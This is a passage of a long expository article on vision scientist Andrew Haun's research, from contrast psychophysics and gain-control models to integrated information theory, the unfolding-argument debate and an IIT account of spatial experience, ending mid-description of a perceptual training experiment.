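# Andrew M. Haun: from visual psychophysics to integrated information theory

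## Haun's career in outline and the early experiments on contrast

Andrew M. Haun is a vision scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies the perception of contrast, edges and blur. Haun also works on integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. In April 2026 the university's staff page, *Andrew Haun, PhD*, listed Haun as an Assistant Scientist in the Department of Psychiatry, at the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness. There Haun describes the aim of the research as understanding "the structure of visual experience, and how it comes about". An undated Cirelli-Tononi Lab profile, *Andrew M Haun, PhD*, lists visual perception and IIT as Haun's research interests.

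Haun took a BA in psychology at the University of Tennessee in 2002 and a PhD in experimental psychology at the University of Louisville in 2009. In Louisville, Haun worked with the vision researchers Edward Essock and Bruce Hansen. Essock's *CV* lists conference papers by the three from 2004 onward, along with some applied work on adding natural colours to night-vision images. Haun then studied picture contrast with Eli Peli at the Schepens Eye Research Institute in Boston; their papers of 2012 and 2013 carry the Schepens address. At Monash University in Melbourne, Haun worked with the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya on recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human brain. Haun later joined Giulio Tononi, the originator of IIT, in Madison, Wisconsin, where the two wrote an account of why visual space feels extended. The staff page gives no dates for the posts between the doctorate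 and the present one, so the years of the moves to Boston, Melbourne and Madison are uncertain. Papers with Tononi go back at least to 2017, according to Neurotree's *Andrew M. Haun, PhD*, a publication list that users of the site can correct. It also lists work with Hansen from 2016 and 2019, so Haun continued to work on vision science after moving to consciousness research.

IIT starts from experience and works towards physics. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022; journal version 2023), Larissa Albantakis, Tononi, Haun and thirteen colleagues begin with the fact that experience exists and add five axioms, or properties that they take every experience to have: it is for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have each property. In IIT, to exist physically is to have causes and effects (cause–effect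 power), so a system that supports an experience must have causes and effects within itself, and these must be specific, unitary, definite and structured. Integrated information, written Φ, measures how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts taken separately. The full set of causes and effects that the parts specify within the system, with their overlaps, is the system's cause–effect structure, and IIT identifies the experience with that structure. Researchers can calculate or approximate these quantities with an algorithm, but according to the review *Integrated information theory* (2026), the theory does not treat consciousness itself as algorithmic.

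All this is a long way from the work that Haun began with, which was about faint stripes and patches of noise.

### The vocabulary of contrast

Psychophysics uses observers' judgements to measure how perception depends on the physical properties of a stimulus. Haun's early work focused mainly on contrast, the size of the light–dark differences in an image relative to its average brightness.

The contrast of a photograph is hard to measure. Michelson contrast divides the difference between an image's highest and lowest brightness by their sum. This suits a pattern of regular stripes, but in a photograph two stray points can determine the result. Root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, the standard deviation of the brightness values divided by their mean, uses every point. Meese, Baker and Summers (2017), in *Perception of global image contrast involves transparent spatial filtering*, illustrate the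 difference with a washed-out television picture into which they pasted one small vivid patch. This picture and one that is vivid all over both have a Michelson contrast of 100%, but their RMS contrasts are 10% and 27%, which is much closer to how the two look. But Haun and Peli (2012), in *Complexities of Complex Contrast*, call RMS contrast a relatively poor predictor of what people see, because it gives equal weight to coarse and fine variation.

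Spatial frequency is how finely an image varies, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle. One cycle is a light bar plus a dark bar. A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees, so eight cycles across the thumb make about 4 cycles per degree. For each spatial frequency, an experimenter can find the threshold, the lowest contrast at which an observer detects the pattern. Sensitivity is the reciprocal of the threshold, and the contrast sensitivity function is the curve showing an observer's sensitivity at each spatial frequency. Kim (2011) explains in *The nature of anisotropy in gain control pools*, a dissertation from Essock's laboratory, that for gratings (smooth stripes) on a blank screen the curve peaks at around 4 cycles per degree and drops on both sides.

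Well above threshold, perceived contrast grows more slowly than physical contrast. Gratings with the same high physical contrast also look about equally strong whether they are coarse or fine, even if their thresholds are far apart. Georgeson and Sullivan described this effect in 1975 and called it contrast constancy.

Finally there is contrast gain control, the suppression of one visual mechanism's response by the activity of others. A mechanism here means a population of neurons tuned to some orientation and some band of spatial frequencies. Models of gain control differ in detail but share a form that fits on one line:

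*r*<sub>f</sub> = *c*<sub>f</sub><sup>p</sup> / (*z*<sub>f</sub> + *w*<sub>f</sub> · Σ *c*<sub>k</sub><sup>q</sup>)

The response *r*<sub>f</sub> of the mechanism for band f is its drive, which depends on the contrast *c*<sub>f</sub> in that band, divided by the sum of a constant *z*<sub>f</sub> and the weighted activity of a pool of mechanisms. The exponents p and q set how steeply drive and suppression grow with contrast. The constant *z*<sub>f</sub> matters mostly at low contrast, so it helps set the threshold, and the contrast sensitivity function enters the model through it. The weight *w*<sub>f</sub> sets how strongly the pool suppresses the mechanism. In much of his early work, Haun was in effect studying how *w* varies, first with orientation and later with spatial frequency.

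### The horizontal effect

People are worse at seeing thin lines and gratings when these are diagonal than when they are horizontal or vertical. Vision scientists call this the oblique effect and have found it in many tasks. But a grating contains only one orientation and one spatial frequency, while an ordinary scene contains many of both.

The amplitude of contrast in scenes falls roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, so each octave (each doubling of frequency) holds about the same amount of contrast. For example, the band from 1 to 2 cycles per degree has about as much as the band from 8 to 16. Experimenters can copy this regularity by making noise with the same spectrum, which shares some of a scene's statistics but contains no objects.

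In 2003 Essock, Hansen and a colleague used such noise and found the reverse of the textbook result. Their observers adjusted the strength of oriented structure until it looked as strong as a standard. Oblique structure looked strongest, vertical next, and horizontal weakest, a pattern called the horizontal effect. Hansen and Essock later varied how much content they added to the noise. A narrow range of orientations at high spatial frequencies still produced the textbook oblique effect, but the horizontal effect replaced it once the added content spanned about 20 degrees of orientation and one octave of frequency. Intermediate ranges produced a blend of the two.

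The Louisville group explained both effects by the uneven distribution of orientation preferences in the visual cortex, where more neurons prefer horizontal than vertical and the fewest prefer oblique. A lone grating excites only the mechanisms tuned to it, and having more of those neurons helps the viewer see it. A pattern with many orientations and frequencies excites all the mechanisms together, and the large population of horizontally tuned neurons then also produces a large suppressive pool. In the formula, *w* is greatest for horizontal and least for oblique. Kim adds that a visual system might work like this because natural scenes contain the most contrast at horizontal orientations and the least at oblique ones, so stronger suppression of the most common orientation evens out the neural response. That is plausible, but the experiments measure the suppression and cannot show its purpose.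 Brain imaging was also inconclusive when Kim wrote. Some studies had found the strongest cortical response to horizontal and vertical patterns, but one from 2010 had found the weakest response to horizontal.

The targets in the earlier experiments had spanned a wide band of spatial frequencies, and nobody knew which frequencies observers were relying on. In a 2010 paper, Haun and Essock therefore measured thresholds for oriented content in separate bands, always against 1/f noise. Thresholds were lowest for content around 8 cycles per degree, about twice the frequency at which sensitivity peaks on a blank screen. The horizontal effect at 8 cycles per degree also closely resembled the one for the full broadband target, and it shrank at lower and higher frequencies. Observers therefore seem to have detected the broadband target largely by its content near 8 cycles per degree.

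They then measured how the threshold for the 8-cycle content changed as the contrast of the background increased. The background was either an identical pattern or broadband 1/f noise. The comparison is useful because an identical pattern mainly drives the mechanism that detects the target, whereas broadband noise also drives neighbouring mechanisms, which should be the source of the suppression. A gain-control model with orientation-dependent suppression best accounted for the thresholds.

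Later experiments have mostly supported this. Kim found separate suppressive pools for different spatial frequencies and flicker rates, all stronger at horizontal. Kim's result came from the same laboratory, so a result from elsewhere is stronger evidence. In a conference poster, *Noise reverses the oblique effect*, Samaha (2024) added pixel noise to a grating and asked a large sample of people to estimate its orientation and rate their uncertainty. Errors and uncertainty rose for horizontal gratings and fell, relatively, for oblique ones. Stronger noise seemed to increase these differences, so Samaha suggested divisive normalization as the explanation, the kind of division in the formula above. Pixel noise does not normally have the 1/f spectrum of a natural scene, so if the result holds, the effect needs a background with many orientations and frequencies, but not one that closely resembles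 a natural scene.

### How much contrast a photograph seems to have

At Schepens, Haun moved from studying what people can detect to studying how strong the contrast looks in a clearly visible picture. Engineers who design displays and compression methods want to predict how good a picture will look, and many of their measures weight the contrast in an image by the contrast sensitivity function and add up the result. Haun and Peli doubted that observers judge contrast this way.

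Their main experiment appeared in 2013 as *Perceived contrast in complex images*. It used 516 photographs, and it went like this:

1. The experimenters split a photograph into eight bands of spatial frequency.
2. They raised or lowered the contrast of each band at random, by up to 8 decibels either way (a factor of about 2.5), and put the bands back together.
3. An observer compared two versions of the picture and chose the one with higher contrast.
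4. Six observers did this in four blocks of 500 trials.

A single choice reveals almost nothing, but because the changes are random, thousands of choices can show which bands influence observers' judgement. A band has influence if observers tend to pick whichever version has more contrast in it, and none if their picks are unrelated to that contrast. Six observers is a small group for most psychology, but it is ordinary in psychophysics, where the strength of the evidence comes from the number of trials per person.

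Content between 1 and 6 cycles per degree dominated the judgements. The contrast sensitivity function peaks in the same range, but weighting contrast by sensitivity does not explain the result. In 2012, Haun and Peli had already simulated an observer who weighted contrast this way, with the usual compressive response to contrast. The simulated observer relied mainly on the lowest spatial frequencies, whereas real observers relied on the middle ones. The model fitted best when the suppressive weight *w*<sub>f</sub> increased towards low frequencies. Haun and Essock's threshold experiments had also suggested that noise suppresses coarse content more than fine. People are most sensitive at about 4 cycles per degree on a blank screen, but Haun and Essock found the lowest thresholds near 8 against 1/f noise.

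On Haun and Peli's model, the result implies that contrast constancy, a finding about gratings seen in isolation, does not hold in photographs. If suppression is stronger at low frequencies whenever a full picture is in view, then equal physical contrasts in a coarse band and a fine band will produce unequal responses and should not look equally strong.

Haun and Peli also argued that picture quality depends on whether contrasts exceed the viewer's current threshold. The visual system adapts to an image, and thresholds rise until they are just below the contrasts in it, so how far a contrast exceeds the blank-screen threshold makes little difference to perception. They illustrated this with two versions of one photograph, altering only detail finer than about 2 cycles per degree. In the first, they took every contrast above 0.15 and cut the excess by three quarters, so that 0.55 became 0.25.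 In the second, they cut only contrasts below 0.15, also by three quarters, so that 0.10 became 0.025. The first version lost about 30% of its RMS contrast in the affected bands and the second lost less than 10%, but the second looks far worse because its weak details are no longer visible, while all the details in the first can still be seen.

This demonstration is striking, but it uses a single image and no measurements from observers. Haun and Peli said they lacked the data they would need, because nobody had measured how much structure the visual system expects at each scale. They also limited the argument to changes in the amount of contrast, and did not know whether it would extend to blur and compression, which also change an image's local structure.

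A year later, Haun and Peli (2013) were more doubtful that contrast psychophysics had much to offer engineers. *Is image quality a function of contrast perception?* reviewed some 25 years of attempts to build quality measures on models of human vision. By then, some of the most successful measures made very little use of such models. They compared a processed picture with its original using image statistics, and they agreed with human ratings about as well as the elaborate models did. Haun and Peli explained this by arguing that researchers had sidestepped the question when they defined quality as the difference between two versions of one image. A measure that worked without the original would need to account for everything from the sharpness of an edge to the gist of a scene, and contrast perception would be one part of it.

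The work of Meese and colleagues in 2017 bears on the perceived-contrast result from another side. They used checkerboards made of tiny striped elements, in which half the elements had a contrast of 8% and the other half anything from 0 to 32%, and observers matched the overall contrast to that of a second pattern. Mostly the stronger half decided the match. But when the experimenters added elements of 4% to elements of 8%, the whole pattern usually looked *weaker* than 8%. No simple sum, average or RMS measure predicts that. A gain-control formula does:

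response = Σ *C*<sup>2.4</sup> / (*z* + Σ *C*<sup>2</sup>)

Weak elements add little to the top of the fraction and relatively more to the bottom. With *z* set to zero, which changes almost nothing at these contrasts, the formula gives the mixture of 4% and 8% the same response as a pattern of about 7.1% contrast. The model had no free parameters, since its values came from earlier work on detection. Three observers who did not know the models gave much the same results as the three experimenters.

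The general claim that perceived contrast depends on mutual suppression rather than a simple total has held up well. The specific claim about low frequencies is less secure. All the checkerboard elements had the same spatial frequency, 2.4 cycles per degree, so the experiment could not test whether suppression grows as patterns get coarser. The two models also partly conflict. Meese and colleagues' model worked only after they removed the spatial filtering stage, and they concluded that this filtering becomes "transparent" once contrasts are clearly visible. Haun and Peli's model, however, is built on bands of spatial frequency. An experiment that varied contrast over both space and frequency might decide between them.

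A sharp edge contains contrast at many spatial frequencies at once, and Haun and Peli noted in the 2013 experiment that an observer cannot see these components separately. Asking people which frequencies made a photograph look strong would have been pointless, so the researchers had to derive the weights of the frequency bands from the statistics of the observers' choices.

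## Work with Naotsugu Tsuchiya: brain recordings and a defence of IIT

With Naotsugu Tsuchiya at Monash, Haun could compare people's judgements with electrical signals from the surface of their brains, whereas the contrast experiments had relied on observers' choices alone. IIT identifies an experience with a cause–effect structure, so similar experiences should have similar structures, and the two should change together. Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017), in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, looked for this correspondence in patients who sometimes saw a face and sometimes missed it.

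The paper lists Haun's first affiliation as the Department of Psychiatry at Wisconsin and the second as Monash. An Endeavour Fellowship from the Australian government paid for part of Haun's work. The preprint, *Contents of Consciousness Investigated as Integrated Information in Direct Human Brain Recordings* (2016), lists the two universities in the same order, so Haun had joined Wisconsin by February 2016. According to the paper's contribution statement, Haun helped to design the research and wrote the paper with Tsuchiya. The statement credits the data analysis to five others, including "M.A.H.", the initials of the neurosurgeon Matthew A. Howard. This may be a slip for Haun's initials, A.M.H.

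### Faces seen and missed

Six patients took part while doctors at the University of Iowa monitored their seizures through electrodes inside the skull. All six had a grid of electrodes over the side of one temporal lobe, and five also had strips underneath it. Doctors placed the electrodes according to medical need, so no two patients had the same coverage.

In the main task, continuous flash suppression, the researchers used mirrors to show one eye a face and the other a rapid series of colourful patterns, which tend to keep the face out of awareness. Each trial had two intervals of 200 milliseconds, both with the patterns but only one with the face. Patients chose the interval they thought contained the face and rated the face's visibility from 1 to 4. At ratings of 1 and 2 their choices were close to guesses, so the researchers counted those faces as unseen and the rest as seen. A patient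 sometimes sees and sometimes misses a face at the same contrast, so a difference in the brain signal between those trials cannot come from a difference in the picture.

In a second task, a face appeared for about 13 milliseconds in one of four patches of 1/f noise, which Haun had also used in Louisville, and more noise soon replaced it. Patients did not rate visibility in this task. The researchers counted a face as seen if the patient identified both its position and its expression correctly, which would happen by chance one time in twelve, and as unseen if the patient got the position wrong. In a third task, faces, houses, tools and coloured patterns stayed in plain view for half a second.

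### From voltages to Φ*

IIT's own Φ cannot feasibly be computed for a brain, so the group used Φ*, a measure that Masafumi Oizumi and others had derived from the statistics of signals over time. Φ* is calculated for a group of channels, each of which is the voltage between two neighbouring electrodes.

1. **Entropy.** The researchers measure how widely the voltages of *n* channels vary within a 200-millisecond window. They assume that the voltages follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which gives *H*(*X*) = ½ log |Σ(*X*)| + ½ *n* log(2π*e*). Here Σ is the matrix of covariances between the channels, and its determinant |Σ| measures their joint spread.
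2. **Mutual information.** They ask how much the uncertainty about the present shrinks once the state a few milliseconds earlier is known: *I* = *H*(*X*<sub>t</sub>) − *H*(*X*<sub>t</sub> | *X*<sub>t−τ</sub>). The lag τ was 1.5, 3, 6 or 12 milliseconds. For a single channel whose variance halves once its past is known, *I* is ½ log 2, or about 0.35.
3. **Partition.** They divide the channels into parts and estimate how much of this information remains if the parts are treated as independent. The result is *I*\*. Four channels allow 14 such divisions.
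4. **Difference.** For each division they compute Φ* = *I* − *I*\*, the information that the division destroys. They keep the value at the weakest division, after a correction that stops unequal or numerous parts from distorting the choice.

For example, if each of two channels predicts only its own future, separating them loses no information and Φ* is zero, however predictable the channels are. If each predicts only the other's future, separating them loses all the information and Φ* equals *I*.

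The group calculated Φ* for every subset of two or more channels. Four channels have 11 such subsets: six pairs, four triples and the full set. Together, the 11 values form the Φ*-pattern. The researchers meant this pattern to correspond to the way an experience contains parts within parts, such as the eyes within a face.

Their main example comes from patient 153, who had four channels, A, B, C and D, over the right fusiform gyrus, a region long associated with seeing faces. When this patient clearly saw a face, ACD had the highest Φ* of all 11 subsets, higher even than the full set ABCD. A larger set can score lower because Φ* measures only the information lost at the weakest division, which in ABCD falls between B and the other three channels. With invented numbers, if the weakest division of ACD destroys 0.3 units of information and separating B from ACD destroys only 0.1, then ACD scores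 0.3 and ABCD scores 0.1. Entropy and mutual information cannot be higher in the smaller set like this, because they grow roughly in proportion to the number of channels.

In this patient, the patterns for seen faces generally built up towards ACD in all three tasks. When the patient missed the face, Φ* was lower, and in the suppression task the pattern built up towards ABC instead.

### How well the patterns matched what patients saw

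One patient's graphs are weak evidence, so Haun and colleagues tested whether patterns from similar experiences resembled each other across the whole group. They computed a pattern from every three trials of the same kind and used 70% of the patterns to find the centre of each category, such as "seen face". They then checked whether the remaining patterns fell near the right centre. They scored the result by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a pattern from the category lies closer to its centre than a pattern from outside does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. They did not tune any weights to improve the score, because they wanted to know whether the patterns themselves resembled each other.

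Φ*-patterns sorted the trials better than patterns of entropy or mutual information from the same channels (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and those two measures did not differ significantly from each other. The overall effect of pattern type was also significant (F(2, 425) = 15.3, p < 0.001). In each of the three patients with enough data, Φ* also did best in the strictest comparison, which used only faces of identical, medium contrast in the suppression task.

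However, the sorting was far from accurate. The paper gives the average AUCs only in graphs, on an axis that ends at 0.70. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the 425 degrees of freedom come from counting different tasks, electrode arrays and overlapping time windows from only six patients as separate data. Differences between patients had a larger effect than the type of pattern did (F(5, 425) = 47.8).

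The way the researchers chose channels could also have favoured Φ*. For each patient, task and electrode array, they took the group of four channels where Φ* rose most after a picture appeared. They made this choice without regard to what the patient saw, but AUC for Φ* tended to be higher where Φ* rose more. They therefore chose channels again by changes in entropy or mutual information. Φ* still scored highest, though the scores fell.

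To avoid choosing altogether, the researchers also scored all three measures at hundreds of locations and examined each measure's share of the scores in each range. If the measures were equally good, each would account for a third. Performance was at chance at most locations, but scores above 0.6 came mostly from Φ*.

This largely answers the worry that the choice of channels created the advantage. It is less convincing as evidence of how strong the advantage is, because neighbouring locations share channels, and a measure will produce more of the highest scores simply if its scores vary more from place to place. Most locations performed at chance, which is unsurprising because much of the temporal lobe has little to do with faces. But this means that a high Φ* alone does not show a match with experience. In patient 153, channels over the supramarginal gyrus, on the side of the brain, also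 had high Φ*, yet their patterns did not follow what the patient saw.

IIT's distinctive claim concerns structure, meaning which parts overlap and which contain others. The sorting procedure, however, treated each pattern as a plain list of 11 numbers. The scores would have been the same if the researchers had swapped the labels of the subsets in the same way for every pattern, so that ACD became AB throughout. The result therefore shows that the 11 numbers carry information about what patients saw, but not that their arrangement mirrors the arrangement of the experience. Haun and colleagues also offered a more ordinary explanation for the success of Φ*, which is that each step of the calculation removes some noise and so makes sorting easier.

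Finally, Φ* is very different from Φ. Haun and colleagues called it an approximation, but the 2026 review *Integrated information theory* rejects that word for any measure computed from brain data. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error, and the review argues that Φ is not well defined for brains. Calculating Φ requires the probabilities of a system's next state given only its present one, but in the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. The review favours the word "proxy", in the sense that GDP is a proxy for living standards. It adds that different proxies for Φ have often moved in opposite directions in the same simple model.

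Haun and colleagues wrote that their procedure was "not a direct test of IIT", because each electrode sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons and they could not measure the larger structure that a local pattern would have to belong to. They proposed comparing patterns during wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep and anaesthesia.

### The unfolding argument

All of this evidence depends on what patients reported. Two years later, *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argued that no evidence of this kind could support IIT.

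Their argument compares feedforward and recurrent networks. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input towards output. A recurrent network has loops, so signals can return to where they started. An engineer could replace a recurrent network that runs for ten steps with a row of ten copies, each sending its signals to the next copy instead of back into itself. The row has no loops but gives the same answers, though it usually needs many more units. Doerig and colleagues call this unfolding. They rely on theorems showing that both kinds of network can match any input–output function as closely as one likes.

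According to IIT, a feedforward network has zero Φ and no experience, while a recurrent network that behaves identically has some of both. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already accepted this in *Consciousness* (2014). They wrote that a feedforward system with the same behaviour as a human brain would be a "perfect" zombie, able to pass for a person without experiencing anything.

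Doerig and colleagues turned this consequence into an objection. Scientists learn about consciousness from reports, or from measurements known to go with reports. The twins give the same reports in every experiment, including those that stimulate the brain directly, since the stimulation is just another input. Doerig and colleagues argued that looking inside the twins does not help either, because the link between brain activity and consciousness is what a theory has to explain, so nobody may assume it in advance. If the unfolded twin's reports count as evidence, they refute IIT. A defender who dismisses them because the twin has zero Φ has assumed the theory, and no observation could then count against it.

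Applied to Haun's study, the argument is that a feedforward copy of patient 153 would press the same buttons and give the same visibility ratings but have no integrated information. On this view, the match between integrated information and the real patient's responses cannot be evidence that integrated information makes the patient conscious. Doerig and colleagues extended the argument to every theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure, including recurrent processing theory, which holds that consciousness arises when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.

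### The reply and the rejoinders

Haun joined the defence in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, 2020). According to a blog post about the reply, SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), the three objected that Doerig and colleagues had reasoned as functionalists or behaviourists from the start. Functionalism is the view that what a system does fixes its mental states, whatever it is made of. Behaviourism considers only outward behaviour. Tsuchiya and colleagues restated the argument's claims with, in effect, "except for consciousness" added, so that the twins are alike in everything an outside observer can record but may still differ in experience. They also thought it fair to use what scientists know about the inside of a human being when comparing a person with a black box.

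The second point matches ordinary practice. People credit one another with experience partly because they are built alike, and nobody treats a recorded cry as evidence that the loudspeaker is in pain. This is a reason to doubt that the twin has experience, but supporters of many theories could give the same reason. It does not show that the twin would lack experience because of its missing loops rather than some other difference from a brain.

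The charge of functionalism is also too broad. Many functionalists care about how a system produces its output, and they could deny that two systems with the same behaviour must share the same mental states. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that even recurrent processing theory can fit with a form of functionalism, if "recurrent" describes the algorithm and not the physical wiring. The charge applies best to someone who accepts only input and output as evidence. Doerig and colleagues come close to this position when they rule out brain activity as a prior sign of consciousness.

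In a 2020 commentary, *Reasonable criteria for functionalists; scarce criteria from [a] phenomenological perspective*, Haun and Tsuchiya addressed the criteria that a theory of consciousness should meet. As the title indicates, they thought the criteria under discussion were reasonable for a functionalist but saw few for someone who starts from phenomenology, the description of experience as it is for the person who has it. The dispute over the unfolding argument involves the same disagreement, since that argument begins with what an experimenter can measure, while IIT takes its axioms from experience.

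The critics replied that starting from experience makes the problem worse for IIT. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argued that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable and so leaves consciousness with no effects of its own. If experience has no influence on reports, nobody can trust reports about experience, including the ones behind IIT's axioms, so accepting IIT would mean giving up the basis for those axioms.

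The twins do not support so strong a claim. According to IIT, the loops in a human brain are part of the physical basis of experience and also help to produce speech, so a person's reports may well depend on them. The fact that an engineer could produce the same words without loops does not show that the loops do nothing in the brain. The objection about evidence is harder to dismiss, because a zombie that described its inner life in the same words would be equally confident about the axioms.

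Other critics generalized the problem. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, argued that a theory should give the same result for any two systems whose states correspond one to one, which IIT does not do. In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued that the problem arises because a theory predicts experience from one set of facts, such as integrated information, while an experimenter infers it from another, such as reports. If the first can vary while the second stays fixed, the prediction and the inference can be made to disagree. Hoel presented unfolding as one case of this problem in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025). The general version is still a problem for IIT, but it weakens the original charge that theories of causal structure have a special defect.

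Tsuchiya returned to the dispute without Haun in a 2023 paper with Usher, Negro and colleagues. *When philosophical nuance matters* proposed that researchers should for now limit the range of systems on which they build a science of consciousness, but leave its methods unrestricted. A theory that does well on human brains would then not be rejected because of hypothetical twins. The drawback is that success with humans would give little evidence about whether the theory holds for very different systems, and IIT is meant to apply to all of them.

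The disagreement was still open in 2025, when *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* described practical, methodological and philosophical challenges to the premises of the unfolding argument. The 2026 review *Integrated information theory* distinguishes "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience, in any system, with the quantities in the theory, from "weak" IIT, which looks for measures that help explain consciousness in particular experimental situations. The unfolding argument is aimed at the strong version. Haun's 2017 study fits the weak version because it compared signals within human brains, and its results would still be of interest even if a network without loops could one day have experiences too.

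## Work with Giulio Tononi: why visual space feels extended

Haun's work with Giulio Tononi in Madison follows the strong version of IIT, which implies that every feature of how an experience feels should have a counterpart in its cause–effect structure. The face study had not tested how the parts of that structure are arranged. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) tried to match this arrangement to an ordinary experience, looking at an empty expanse such as the night sky.

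Haun and Tononi chose to study space rather than colour or pain because people can take the experience of space apart by introspection. People can attend to one part of an expanse after another and notice how the parts fit together, but nobody can find smaller parts in the experience of blue.

### Spots and their relations

Haun and Tononi call any part of the expanse a spot. A spot can be as small as a star or as large as the whole sky, and it need not contain anything visible. If a star appears in a dark patch, they argue, the place where it appears was already part of the experience. In their view, four relations among spots produce spatial extendedness, the felt quality of a continuous expanse:

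- Reflexivity: every spot overlaps itself.
- Inclusion: every spot contains other spots or lies within them.
- Connection: every spot partly overlaps some other spot, and the overlap is also a spot.
- Fusion: every spot partly overlaps some other spot, and the two together also make a spot.

The exceptions are the whole expanse, which lies within nothing larger, and the smallest points, which contain nothing smaller. Reflexivity matters on the physical side because some networks lack it, even though the property sounds trivial.

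Other spatial features follow from these relations. A spot's region is the set of spots it contains, and its size is how many it contains. Its location is the set of spots that contain it, as an address places a house within a street, a town and a country. Its boundary is the set of the smallest spots that connect to it, and the distance between two spots is the smallest spot that they both extend to.

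### A grid worked by hand

For the physical side, Haun and Tononi simulated a row of eight units, A to H, each either on or off. Every unit has a strong connection to itself (weight 1) and weak lateral connections to its immediate neighbours (weight ¼). If *x* is the weighted sum of a unit's active inputs, the chance that the unit will be on at the next step is

*p*(on) = *x*<sup>5</sup> / (¼ + *x*<sup>5</sup>)

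For example, an off unit with both neighbours on has *x* = ½, so its chance of switching on is 1/9, or about 0.11. With only one neighbour on, the chance is about 0.004.

In IIT, a group of units counts as something in its own right only if it has a cause and an effect that its parts, taken separately, do not. The theory calls this cause and effect a distinction. To see whether C and D together specify one when the whole row is off, one can calculate as follows:

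1. Treat every unit outside the pair as a coin flip. C and D are off, so only B might switch C on, and only E might switch D on. The chance that both C and D stay off is 0.9961.
2. Cut the links between C and D, so that each receives a coin flip in place of the other's state. C and D can now each have two active neighbours, and the chance that both stay off drops to 0.9414.
3. Compare the two: φ = 0.9961 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9961 / 0.9414) ≈ 0.081. Lower-case φ measures how irreducible a single cause or effect is, whereas Φ applies to the whole system.
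4. Repeat the comparison for the pair's causes, looking back one step. This gives 0.052, and the smaller of the two values counts.

The result is above zero, so CD specifies a distinction. In a row without lateral connections, the cut in step 2 would remove nothing. The two probabilities would be equal, so φ would be zero, and neither CD nor any larger group would specify a distinction. Haun and Tononi therefore think that a map without these connections could not support spatial experience. Each of its units might respond to a different place, but nothing inside the system would relate those places to each other.

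They applied the test to all 255 possible groups in the row, and 133 passed. That number fits the rule that a group passes if no gap inside it is wider than one unit. CD, CE and CDF pass, but CF does not, because C and F are too far apart to share a neighbour.

The four relations then appear among the distinctions. The cause and the effect of CDE fall on the same units, so CDE overlaps itself. It contains DE and lies within CDEF. It partly overlaps DEF, and their overlap, DE, is also a distinction, which gives connection. Together CDE and DEF make up CDEF, another distinction, which gives fusion. The derived features carry over as well. The distance between BC and FG is BCDEFG, and the boundary of ABCD is DE alone because the row ends at A.

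Of the 133 distinctions, 117 were extended in at least one direction, towards larger or smaller distinctions. The other 16 each covered a single unit. For comparison, Haun and Tononi scrambled the connections of the same number of units. The scrambled network had 153 distinctions, but none were extended, and 18 did not overlap themselves. To represent a star in the sky, they switched on units CDEF in the original row. This changed the strength of many relations but left the structure generally extended. They also examined part of a two-dimensional grid and found the same relations.

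### Maps without lateral connections

The visual cortex has maps of the retina, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places, and dense lateral connections. Some structures deeper in the brain have the map but few lateral connections. Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, built a small model of each kind of structure. In both models, seven light receptors fed seven middle units, which drove four muscle units that turned the eye towards a bright dot. The models differed only in whether the middle units had weak lateral connections.

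In 2,000 simulated runs, both models typically centred the dot within 50 steps. Their responses to each input were almost the same (correlation 0.97), and an experimenter could work out the dot's position equally well from either. But by IIT's analysis, the middle layer of the grid specified a single structure with 79 distinctions, while the map split into seven separate units with one distinction each. Grasso and colleagues concluded that the map could have no spatial experience, however well it followed the dot.

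The simulation shows that a system's behaviour and its map of the retina do not determine its cause–effect structure, but the conclusion that only the grid could see the dot depends on accepting IIT. The two systems closely resemble the twins in the unfolding argument, though Doerig and colleagues treated the twins as evidence against the theory.

Grasso and colleagues also cited anatomical evidence. Damage to the visual cortex on one side can remove half of visual space from both perception and imagination, often without the patient noticing. Damage to the pretectal nuclei, small midbrain structures that map the retina and help control eye movements, affects visual experience only indirectly. This fits the account, but the cortex and these nuclei differ in many other ways. Haun and Tononi also noted that the superior colliculus, another midbrain structure, has a grid-like organization. Lateral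 wiring alone therefore cannot distinguish conscious regions from unconscious ones. IIT also requires the system that supports an experience to have a higher Φ than any overlapping system, but nobody can calculate Φ for a brain.

Suppose a surgeon scrambled the connections from the receptors to the grid, then scrambled the connections to the muscles to compensate. The eye would still follow the dot, but the model makes the odd prediction that a dot moving smoothly across the retina would seem to jump around at random. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm this if the surgeon had also changed the connections that produce speech to compensate.

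### Making two dots look closer together

Before publishing the full account, Haun and Tononi tested one of its consequences with the kind of psychophysics Haun had practised since Louisville. In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space* (2017), Song, Haun and Tononi reasoned that if lateral connections determine how far apart two places look, strengthening the connections between those places should make them look closer together.

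They could not directly strengthen connections in the human brain, so they adapted a training method that strengthens connections in cats' brains. Thirty people stared at a central mark while two dots flashed together to the right of it, one above the other, 275 times in two minutes. Before and after training, the participants compared the gap between two dots on the trained side with a gap on the other side. Each person completed seven runs, with training dots between 3.2 and 5.6 degrees apart.

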